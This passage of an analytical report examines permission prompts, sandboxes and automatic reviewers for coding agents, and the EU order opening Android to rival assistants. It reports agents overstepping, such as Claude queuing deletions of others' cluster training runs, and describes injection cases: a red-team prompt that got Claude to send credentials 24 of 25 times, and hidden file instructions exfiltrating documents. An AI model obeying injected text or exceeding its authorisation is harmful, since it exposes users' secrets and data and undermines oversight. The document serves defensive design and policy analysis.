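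However, the tutorial on Cowork describes prompts from Copilot and mentions no limits imposed by Windows, such as a separate account or a container. If the prompts are part of the agent's own software, a fault in that software could remove them. The Copilot app is also missing from both of Millward's lists of products that support MXC or soon will, although Microsoft plans to let Copilot organise files, troubleshoot the PC and run workflows on it with the user's permission.

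That doesn't prove Copilot runs uncontained on the PC. Millward's list of future products is incomplete, and Copilot could use the agent workspace or another restriction. Some of Cowork's work may also run on Microsoft's servers, as it does for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a container on the user's PC can't limit what happens there. But Copilot is a more important test than GitHub Copilot CLI, which mostly attracts programmers, because Pureinfotech describes the Copilot app as the default on everyone's taskbar. Microsoft could settle this by publishing which account Copilot's local actions run under, which folders that account can open and whether the user can turn the restrictions off.

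## Coding agents: what permission checks cost

Microsoft's new Copilot app still asks the user before it deletes a file or sends a message. Whether these questions are worth the interruption depends on how often they come up and how many mistakes they prevent. The best figures on both come from coding agents, which may run hundreds of commands in a session.

Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google work in a terminal, where they read and edit a project's files and run commands. On most computers they are third-party agents, because another company made the operating system. But each developer supplies both the agent and the program that checks its requests, so it could exempt its own agent from those checks as easily as Microsoft or Apple could exempt theirs. Instead, these companies have tried asking the user about each risky action, confining the agent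 to a sandbox, and having a second model decide in the user's place.

### A prompt for each action

*Policy engine*, part of Google's Gemini CLI documentation, describes default rules that let the agent read files freely but require the user's approval to change a file or run a command. Users can choose a "yolo" mode that approves everything. Claude Code started with much the same default rules.

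Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all prompts, because most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. To find out whether users were reading the prompts, Anthropic needed some that it knew were dangerous.

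It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. In each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

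The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and Anthropic was about to make auto mode its default. People protecting their own company's database would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were equally low at the start. It fits habituation, in which people stop noticing a repeated warning, though tiredness may explain part of it.

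Wu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) that researchers have long known about prompt fatigue in other software. A phone app prompts the user for a few things, such as their location, whereas an agent may need many pieces of data for one request. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through may create an illusion of oversight.

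Many users also get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of Claude Code's active terminal users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of those rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff allowed every command beginning with "python". These users have in effect exempted the agent from the checks themselves, which is what Microsoft feared Vista's users would do.

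When Claude Code asks users to approve a plan for a whole job, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections are presumably about software design rather than safety, but they suggest that people will read a question if it comes once per job and describes something they care about.

### A sandbox with fixed limits

A sandbox lets the agent work within set limits without asking permission. In Claude Code's version, commands can read files and write inside the project folder, but they can't use the network unless the user allows it. According to Anthropic, this cut permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both files and the network need limits. A misled agent with open network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could tamper with the sandbox to get onto the network.

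By default, the operating system sandboxes Codex, typically limiting it to the current project, and its network access is off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes how the company also keeps its own staff's copies of Codex in the sandbox and restricts the addresses those copies can contact. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

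Gemini CLI's sandbox is optional. Its default profile on a Mac limits where the agent can write but leaves the network open, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. By Anthropic's reasoning, this profile protects the user's files from damage much better than from theft.

Sandboxes have drawbacks too, although users see fewer of them. Somebody has to adjust the limits whenever the agent needs a new tool or address, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". A sandbox may also leave parts of the agent unconfined. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines the commands the agent runs, but that its file tools and any connected tool servers still run directly on the computer. Users who want to confine everything have to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine, much as Microsoft's new containers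 allow on Windows.

Fixed limits help most when the user has been fooled. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, testing the company's defences, emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran it 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A permission request would have gone to the deceived employee. A model checking whether the action matched the user's wishes would have found that it did, because the user had entered the instruction. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of the agent's reach, or blocked the outside server, would still have stopped the transfer.

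### Approval by a second model

When an agent needs to go beyond its limits, a person or another agent still has to decide whether to allow it. Codex's Auto-review feature sends the request to a separate agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. In the sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer that would otherwise have gone to the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

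Anthropic's auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. It allows reading and editing within the project and has a model review almost everything else. If the model refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

These reviewers make mistakes. OpenAI's caught 99.3% of injected instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code, but 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went further than the user had asked. An early version of Anthropic's reviewer let through 17% of a set of only 52 real actions that had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't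 clearly authorise erasing its history.

Anthropic said auto mode is a big improvement for people who had switched permission checks off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every permission prompt carefully. Its later tests went better, with none of 720 injection attempts succeeding against its newer models in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

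The two companies disagree about what information the reviewer should receive. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, so that neither those explanations nor text on a hostile web page can lead the reviewer to approve something. But the reviewer then can't always determine where a detail came from, such as the name of a job the agent wants to cancel. OpenAI's reviewer receives tool output and the agent's visible messages, which give it more context but also give an attacker more opportunity to influence it.

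Wu and colleagues tried predicting the user's answer instead. They asked 205 people which data an assistant should share in various situations, and built a model that matched people's choices 85.1% of the time. But participants often gave the assistant too much access or too little, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. On its business plans, people who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Users chose their own mode in both comparisons, so the differences may be partly due to the people and their projects. The 25% is still the closest measure here of how much work approval prompts prevent, and it is large enough for a developer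 to take seriously.

### Where the three tools enforce their limits

How useful any of these arrangements is depends on how well the tools enforce it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this by treating the agent as a small operating system, since it manages files, starts processes and keeps records between sessions. Processors have levels of privilege called rings, and the core of an operating system runs in ring 0, with full control. The title means that an agent has no less privileged level for text it shouldn't trust. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, whether it came from the user's request or from a downloaded file.

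The researchers listed 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks on operating systems and looked for the equivalent of each in today's agents:

| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the operating system's version | 11 |
| Present, but the protection relies on the model or has gaps | 26 |
| Present, but works differently | 14 |
| Missing | 65 |

Most of the missing ones are protections, such as separate levels of privilege, limits on resources and records that the agent can't alter.

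These totals don't measure danger, because the list gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary, and the operating system underneath still protects the computer in ways the agent doesn't. Most of the verdicts come from analysing documentation and design, but Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The results matched their analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven and changed the verdict from missing to partly present for two.

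In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool's own commands, to test whether the surrounding program would block an action regardless of what the model did. In other runs, a real model chose the actions. The researchers used the same OpenAI model in all three products, so the results are about the programs around the model and provide little evidence of how Claude or Gemini would behave in them.

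In the experiments, limits often applied to one of an agent's tools and not to the agent as a whole. When an agent started a helper agent, the helper received the same freedom to write files as its parent in all 45 runs, even if its job was smaller. Claude Code and Codex both have automatic reviewers, and when the researchers made the reviewing model fail or return nonsense, both products blocked the action every time. However, both reviewers read text that the agent under review had written.

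Sometimes the model's behaviour made up for a missing check. In two of the three products, the file-writing tools had no check to stop the agent from overwriting a change that someone else had just made. The change still survived in all 99 valid runs with a real model, because the model reread the file or added to it without replacing it. A new model may not do the same, so these runs don't show that an agent can do without the check.

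Li and colleagues conclude that permission checks must be enforced outside the model. They find that a rule written into the agent's instructions meets none of Anderson's three criteria from 1972, because the model may ignore the rule, hostile text can override it, and nobody can verify in advance that it will hold. A sandbox enforced by the computer meets all three. The checks must also cover every tool the agent can use. All three products left some tools unchecked, so a well-known developer's name on the agent was no sign that its checks were complete.

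### When an exemption would pay

A simple model puts the time that prompts take on the same scale as the harm they prevent. Exempting an agent from a check pays only if

n × c > p × (Lu − Lm)

where:

- n is the number of checks avoided in some period, such as a month;
- c is the cost of each check, including the interruption;
- p is the chance, over the same period, that the agent is misled or makes a serious mistake;
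- Lu is the average loss from such a failure without checks, and Lm the average loss with them.

The left side is what the exemption saves, and the right side is the extra loss to expect from it.

Suppose a programmer's time is worth $90 an hour and an agent asks for permission 1,000 times a month. At ten seconds each, the prompts cost 25 cents apiece and $250 a month. Suppose also that the agent has a 2% chance each month of a serious failure, which costs $20,000 if nothing stops it. These numbers and those in the table are invented, with two exceptions. The 14% and the 84% drop in prompts used to calculate the sandbox's cost come from Anthropic's results.

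| Arrangement | Share of the loss prevented | Monthly cost of checks | Expected monthly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | None | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Prompts that the user reads carefully | 90% | $250 | $40 | $290 |
| Prompts that the user mostly clicks through | 14% | $250 | $344 | $594 |
| Sandbox with some remaining prompts | 70% | $60 | $120 | $180 |

With a careful user, Lm is $2,000. The right side of the formula is then 2% of $18,000, or $360, which is more than the $250 the prompts cost, so the exemption isn't worthwhile. With a user who approves out of habit, Lm rises to $17,200 and the right side falls to $56. The exemption now appears worthwhile, although the agent is as dangerous as before. Someone who clicks without reading might take only two seconds per prompt, which would cut the cost of the prompts to $50 and make them barely worth keeping.

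Adding prompts can therefore weaken the case for having any. It increases n, and it also raises Lm if people pay less attention to the fiftieth prompt than to the fifth. A developer who sees only those two columns of figures might reasonably exempt its agent from permission checks.

But the sandbox does better than either. It costs $60, which covers 160 remaining prompts and $20 of upkeep, and prevents $280 of expected loss. High prompt costs may therefore be a reason to replace prompts with silent limits, which block an action without asking anyone, rather than to exempt the agent. An automatic reviewer could also do well if attackers don't learn to fool it, since it costs little and rarely interrupts.

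The formula has no term for who made the agent, so the developer's identity matters only if it changes p or the losses. Suppose a vendor has tested its own agent so well that p is 1% instead of 2%. Careful prompts would then prevent $180 of loss at a cost of $250, so it would make sense to drop them. The sandbox would still be worth having, because it would prevent $140 of loss for $60. It would cost more than it saved only if p fell below about 0.43%, and then a third-party agent with the same p and losses should run without it too. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) makes a similar assumption in its access-control system, which treats every agent as untrusted whatever its origin or intent.

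A vendor may also be able to reduce the losses, for example by restoring deleted files quickly. But it can increase them by giving its agent deeper access than a rival's agent could get.

The model leaves some things out, and most of them count against exemption. It uses averages, but a small company might not survive the month when the failure happens, however much time it had saved. It treats p as fixed, although attackers have more reason to target an exempt agent, as they did with Explorer in Windows 7. The benefit and the loss may also fall on different people, since the vendor gains customers when its agent runs smoothly, but the customer usually bears the loss.

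### Jobs that fixed limits don't cover

Silent limits work well for editing and testing code in one folder, because the developer can say beforehand what the agent needs. They protect much less against harm inside the permitted area. An agent that may edit a project can also delete it or introduce a subtle security flaw. A backup can restore the deleted files, but somebody has to notice the flaw before it can be fixed.

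Limiting which addresses an agent can contact fails if the agent needs a service that an attacker can also use. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that must reach Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the address was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed the flaw by also checking that each request carried the credentials issued for that session. The EchoLeak attack exploited a similar weakness in Microsoft's image policy.

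Research on the open web is awkward because nobody can list the useful sites in advance. The agent needs either a very broad list of allowed sites or frequent exceptions, and the exceptions bring back the permission prompts.

The hardest cases are actions that may be right or wrong depending on what the user wants, such as paying an invoice, emailing a client or changing a live system. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended other people's training runs. A fixed rule against stopping processes would also have blocked much legitimate work. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran, but a reviewer that sometimes mistakes a vague request for consent is a weak safeguard for a job of that size. These decisions are worth a person's attention, and a user who gets three questions in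 10,000 actions is more likely to read them than one who gets 720.

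## Android in the European Union: equal system access for Gemini and its rivals

A coding agent can do most of its work inside one folder, but a phone assistant becomes more useful with every part of the phone it can reach, such as the microphone, the screen, messages and the controls of other apps. On Android, Google gives its own assistant, Gemini, access to all of these and denies rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude access to most of them. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered Google to give rivals the same access. The case directly tests the argument that some functions need deep access and that only the vendor's agent can safely have it.

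### What Gemini can do that an ordinary app can't

Android users can install ChatGPT and talk to it, but it runs as an ordinary app. Scott Morton's *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, describes what it lacks. For example, a phone can listen for "Hey Google" all day because it uses a separate low-power chip, but Google has closed that chip to other companies' wake words. Holding down the home button also opens a Google tool, which receives whatever is on the screen.

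Gemini can also look things up across the user's apps. Android keeps a searchable store of data that apps have chosen to put there, but only the default assistant can read it. A phone has only one default assistant at a time, so a rival can't use the store alongside Gemini. Google's services draw on this kind of information to make suggestions without being asked. For example, if the user's partner sends a message asking about a flight, the phone can display the flight number from an email.

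Gemini can act in other apps in two ways. It can directly call fixed actions that some developers offer it, such as "send a message". For other jobs, it can open an app in a separate virtual window, read the screen and tap the buttons while the user does something else. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), which explains the July decision, gives the example of ordering a meal through a delivery app.

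The gap is narrower for language models that run on the phone, which work offline and can keep data on the device. Google already lets other developers use its small model, Gemini Nano. The Commission wants those developers to get the same performance from it as Google's services do, and to be able to run their own models with equal access to the phone's processor and memory.

### The duty to share and its exception

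The order is based on Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law regulating the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must let other companies connect, free of charge, to the same features of its operating system "as are available to services or hardware provided by the gatekeeper". The access rivals can demand therefore depends on the access the gatekeeper gives its own products. Davidson complained in 2009 that Windows 7 treated other companies' programs unfairly, but had no such law to invoke.

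The article's exception lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop other companies' access from compromising the integrity of its system, provided it can justify them. The Commission has read "integrity" narrowly. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal analysis, quotes the Commission's March 2025 decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. The Commission held there that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusing access. It also held that Apple could not justify a restriction by "the mere fact that third parties are not the gatekeeper", because an outsider can't verify that kind of trust.

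The Commission had already rejected authorship as a reason to trust software before it turned to AI assistants. But an assistant that reads every message poses different risks from a headset. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Opening Pandora's Interface* argues that the narrow reading suits assistants badly, because the law would then protect what appears on a user's screen less than it protects users who install apps from outside the official store.

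### From the April draft to the July decision

On 27 January 2026 the European Commission opened specification proceedings, which set out how a gatekeeper must comply with an existing duty. It published draft measures for Android on 27 April and asked for comments (*Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, 2026). Under the draft, Google would have had to make most of the changes by 1 January 2027. Apple, which had no legal stake in the case but could face similar demands, objected that the draft relied on consent screens and gave Google no clear way to block bad actors.

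The Commission adopted the binding decision on 16 July. It postponed most of the changes and let Google require certification for the features it considered most sensitive. Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features in the decision, but the Commission's own list has 11:

| Feature | What an assistant can do with it | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses and holds it | No |
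| Wake word | Open when the user says a phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Central store of app data | Search what apps have saved on the phone | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Call actions that other apps offer | Yes |
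| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Built-in models | Use the models that come with Android | No |
| Own models | Install and run other models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is doing something else | No |

Google must offer all of this free, including on Android phones from other manufacturers. The user has to consent, and app developers can decide which data and actions to make available to assistants. Google, however, must open several of its own apps, including Gmail and Calendar. Access must work as well for rivals as for Google's services, with no added friction for the user. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own use, it must give rivals the function at the same time.

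The Commission set these deadlines:

- By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms for certification.
- By 1 May 2027, it publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks.
- By 1 August 2027, the features work for rivals, or earlier if Android 18 comes out before then.
- By 1 August 2028, several assistants can listen for their own wake words at once.

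The European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will start to benefit "as of July 2027", but the deadline is 1 August.

### Certification for rivals, none for Gemini

To use any of the five restricted features, a rival may have to show that its assistant meets standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google or independent certifiers can assess the assistant. Wolters Kluwer reports that it must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and that its developer must keep up with new vulnerabilities and have procedures for testing how well the assistant resists attack. The assistant must also have advanced reasoning abilities, though these don't establish that it is safe.

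Gemini doesn't appear to need certification. The Commission's explanation applies the conditions to "third parties" and does not require Gemini to meet them. Wolters Kluwer describes certification as a requirement that rivals must meet before they can match Gemini. The conditions have to be objective and non-discriminatory, so a rival might be able to challenge one that Gemini itself would fail, but that challenge would not oblige Google to submit Gemini for assessment.

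This exemption depends on who made the agent, although the decision is meant to secure equal access. If Google put Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did badly in Gray Swan's tests, into its phone assistant, the assistant could use screen automation without an outside assessment. A rival's assistant would have to wait for a certificate, however well its model had done in the tests.

Certification also gives Google considerable power over its competitors. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of serious and immediate harm to users, but the measures don't define how strong that evidence must be. Wolters Kluwer finds this hard to reconcile with the 2025 Apple decision, under which a gatekeeper must not choose who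 benefits from the law. It thinks the more likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than watches or headsets.

That explanation is reasonable and would justify testing every agent, but it doesn't justify letting a competitor run the test or exempt its own agent. FSFE's *DMA* (2026), a statement from a free-software group, goes further and says developers should not need any agreement with Google to use Android's features. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) would keep a test for deep access but base it on certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Google would then no longer set the standard, although a product's certificate doesn't necessarily establish how often its model follows injected instructions.

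### Google's security case

On the day of the decision, Google said in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers vet them. Three weeks later, two heads of Android security, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), made the company's fullest argument in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They welcome certification in principle but argue that the decision leaves three gaps in it.

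They object most strongly to the treatment of ambient data. Google has to let any app apply for live microphone, camera and screen input without certification, and they say malware writers want exactly this kind of continuous, hidden access. The objection has force because an uncertified assistant can read a private message on the screen just as a certified one can, and an ordinary app can usually send data over the internet. Since text from strangers also appears on the screen, an uncertified assistant could have all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" that makes data theft likely.

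However, the word "hidden" doesn't fit well with the Commission's text, which gives rivals this input on the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google. Under that wording, Google could display a clear signal whenever an assistant is listening or watching, as long as Gemini triggers it too. It could also block every assistant, including Gemini, from seeing a banking app. The decision makes it hard for Google to impose a safeguard on rivals alone, but gives it more freedom to impose safeguards that apply to every assistant.

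They also complain that users can bypass certification and grant a function such as screen automation to any app. The Commission doesn't describe a bypass in those terms in its explanation, but it does say that users will "always be able to explicitly consent" to any feature for the assistants they install. If that consent can replace a certificate, scammers will try to talk people into giving it. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, suggests that scammers would often succeed. A bypass for experts could be useful, but it would need to be harder to use than a normal permission prompt, which might conflict with the rule against added friction.

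Kleidermacher and Liderman say that outside certifiers could admit an assistant "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". This is hard to reconcile with Wolters Kluwer's account, in which Google approves those certifiers and can revoke certificates. They may mean only that Google doesn't review each application. They want Google to make the final decision on approval, suspension and revocation, which would let it decide whether its main competitors may compete.

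Twelve security specialists signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they could gain from a stricter scheme, though they also know how such schemes fail. The post cites a survey estimate of $442 billion lost to scams in one year. That shows how much criminals can gain from a phone, but not how much more they would gain from the new features.

The Commission answers that the DMA lets Google take necessary and proportionate measures, that EU privacy and security laws still apply to every assistant, and that users decide which assistants to install and what each may access. It calls these safeguards "robust". The Commission also added certification after the April draft, which answers the charge that it ignored security. But the privacy and security laws mostly punish careless developers after the fact, and user consent has performed worst of the safeguards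 in tests. The Commission has not explained publicly why an assistant should need less vetting to read the whole screen than to change the screen's brightness.

Google and Apple also argue that other developers have weaker incentives to protect the phone. A user whose phone leaks private messages may well blame the phone's maker. But OpenAI and Anthropic would lose customers over a leak too, and Google has a commercial reason to find rivals unsafe. Tech Policy Press' *Google Android Antitrust Ruling* accepts that the security concerns may be real but denies that they justify the incumbent's control where less restrictive alternatives exist. Google's incentives also didn't prevent the flaw that let an extension use the camera through Gemini's panel in Chrome.

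### The appeal

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed to the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, against this decision and a separate one on sharing search data. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* that Google said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android". Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* adds that Google considers Android already open. Most of Google's public statement was about the search data, so it contains little about the legal arguments on Android.

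The court has not yet ruled. An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Google still has to publish its draft certification terms by February. The July proceedings could not lead to a fine, but a company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue, or up to 20% for repeated breaches.

In July 2026 the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its gatekeeper status, but it did not settle whether the interoperability duty is lawful. Apple had argued that the duty was unlawful, and the court ruled that argument inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Google may have a better chance of getting an answer because it is challenging a decision that applies the duty directly.

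### Two ways to make access equal

A host can treat agents equally by giving rivals the privileges of its own agent, or by putting its own agent under the checks that rivals face. The first option weakens security, while the second strengthens it. If Gemini can read the screen without an assessment and other agents can't, removing the assessment for everyone lets more unassessed programs read the screen. Requiring Gemini to pass the assessment leaves no unassessed program with that access.

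Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose that an assistant with deep access has a 2% chance each year of letting an attacker take it over, that certification halves this, and that the risks are independent:

| Assistants with deep access on one phone | Chance of at least one takeover in a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini, uncertified | 2.0% |
| Gemini and three rivals, all uncertified | 7.8% |
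| Gemini uncertified, three rivals certified | 4.9% |
| Gemini and three rivals, all certified | 3.9% |

The July decision resembles the third row for the restricted features and the second row for ambient data. Certifying Gemini as well as its rivals reduces the security risk that competition adds but doesn't remove it, because four certified assistants are still riskier than one uncertified one. The added risk is smaller for someone who replaces Gemini with a rival and turns off Gemini's access, and it disappears if the rival is the safer of the two.

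Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a commentary by a critic of the decision, doubts that the decision allows Google to reduce Gemini to an ordinary app in the EU instead of raising its rivals to the level of system software, because Gemini already has the functions and the measures assume that Google will open them. That seems right for the 11 features, which Google is now under a binding order to provide. For a new feature outside the decision, Google has to give rivals only what it gives itself, so it could avoid the duty by keeping the feature out of Europe. Apple has so far chosen not to offer its new AI version of Siri on iPhones there.

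Withholding the functions protects users from their risks but also denies them a useful assistant. Google could avoid this loss by voluntarily having Gemini certified, which the Commission's explanation does not rule out. The assessor would have to be independent of Google, since a certificate that Google issued to itself would add little to its existing testing.

France's competition authority addressed a similar imbalance on 31 March 2025, when it fined Apple €150 million over App Tracking Transparency, the iPhone prompt that other companies' apps must show before they track a user across apps and websites. The authority did not object to the aim of protecting privacy, but found Apple's implementation neither necessary nor proportionate. App publishers had to obtain consent twice, once through Apple's prompt and once through their own to comply with privacy law. The authority also found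 that Apple did not ask users of its own apps for consent to collect their data for advertising until iOS 15, in 2021, and that it then asked only once, while publishers still had to ask twice.

The French finding was about unequal consent, and Apple's own apps did show prompts at least some of the time. Apple could have equalized treatment by dropping its prompt for publishers, which would have made tracking easier, or by asking twice in its own apps, which would have annoyed people for little benefit. A single clear question that satisfied the law for everyone would have been better than either. A regulator that measures only the difference between a vendor and its rivals can't distinguish between these outcomes, so it also has to specify the level of protection that both must meet.

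### Which part needs deep access

Waking an assistant by voice requires something to listen all the time, and screen automation requires something that can see and operate other apps. The assistant itself doesn't need these powers, because Android can run the listening chip and the virtual window, then pass the assistant only the sound or picture it needs for the task. The privileged part is then in the operating system, and the assistant is one of several programs that use it.

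Apple (2026) makes much the same technical point in its response to the April draft. It says an operating system can limit what content reaches each app, capture the screen in a process that no app can touch, and leave sensitive areas out of the image. Apple presents this as a reason not to give rivals direct access, but the same design would protect users from a misled Siri or Gemini. The design works for any assistant whose requests go through it, so a vendor loses some of that protection if it lets its own assistant bypass the design.

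Wake words show how such a division would work and where it is hard to make. A rival has to supply the sound pattern that the chip listens for. If the rival also decides whether the chip detected the phrase correctly, a dishonest app could treat any conversation as the wake word and start recording. Apple complained that the April draft left this decision to app developers and would have let the app keep recording until the user finished. A safer arrangement would have Android confirm the phrase, show that recording had started and stop it after a period of silence. The same rules could apply to "Hey Google".

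Apple proposes to go further and have a trusted agent in the operating system handle requests from all outside assistants. ChatGPT, for instance, would ask this agent to find a booking or send a message, and would never access the user's apps directly. That would reduce what each rival could access. But in the same document Apple insists on "deterministic, system-wide safeguards", and an AI agent is not deterministic. Someone who misled the trusted agent could use its access to everything, so it would be a more valuable target than any single assistant. It would need fixed limits enforced by ordinary code. Daring Fireball noted in July that Apple had not published technical details, so it is too early to judge whether the design includes such limits.

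There is also evidence that agents from other companies can hold deep access. Kleidermacher and Liderman describe phone makers that build vetted third-party assistants into their devices, which they present as safe. If it is, the safety comes from the vetting and from the phone maker's control over the system, because the assistants' developers don't make the operating system. These partnerships show that an assistant doesn't technically have to be Gemini to have this access. But they are few and depend on contracts, so they don't show that Google could safely give it to thousands of apps.

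The July decision doesn't guarantee that Gemini and its rivals will use the same channel into the system. The April draft often required Google to open particular programming interfaces, the documented means by which one program requests a service from another. Wolters Kluwer finds that the final version more often requires only an equivalent result. Google could therefore build a new, well-guarded channel for rivals and leave Gemini on its old one. Testing whether the two channels had the same speed and functions would not show whether they had the same security checks. If Gemini used the rivals' channel, Google would have a strong reason to make it fast and safe, and outsiders who tested it would also be testing the security checks applied to Gemini.
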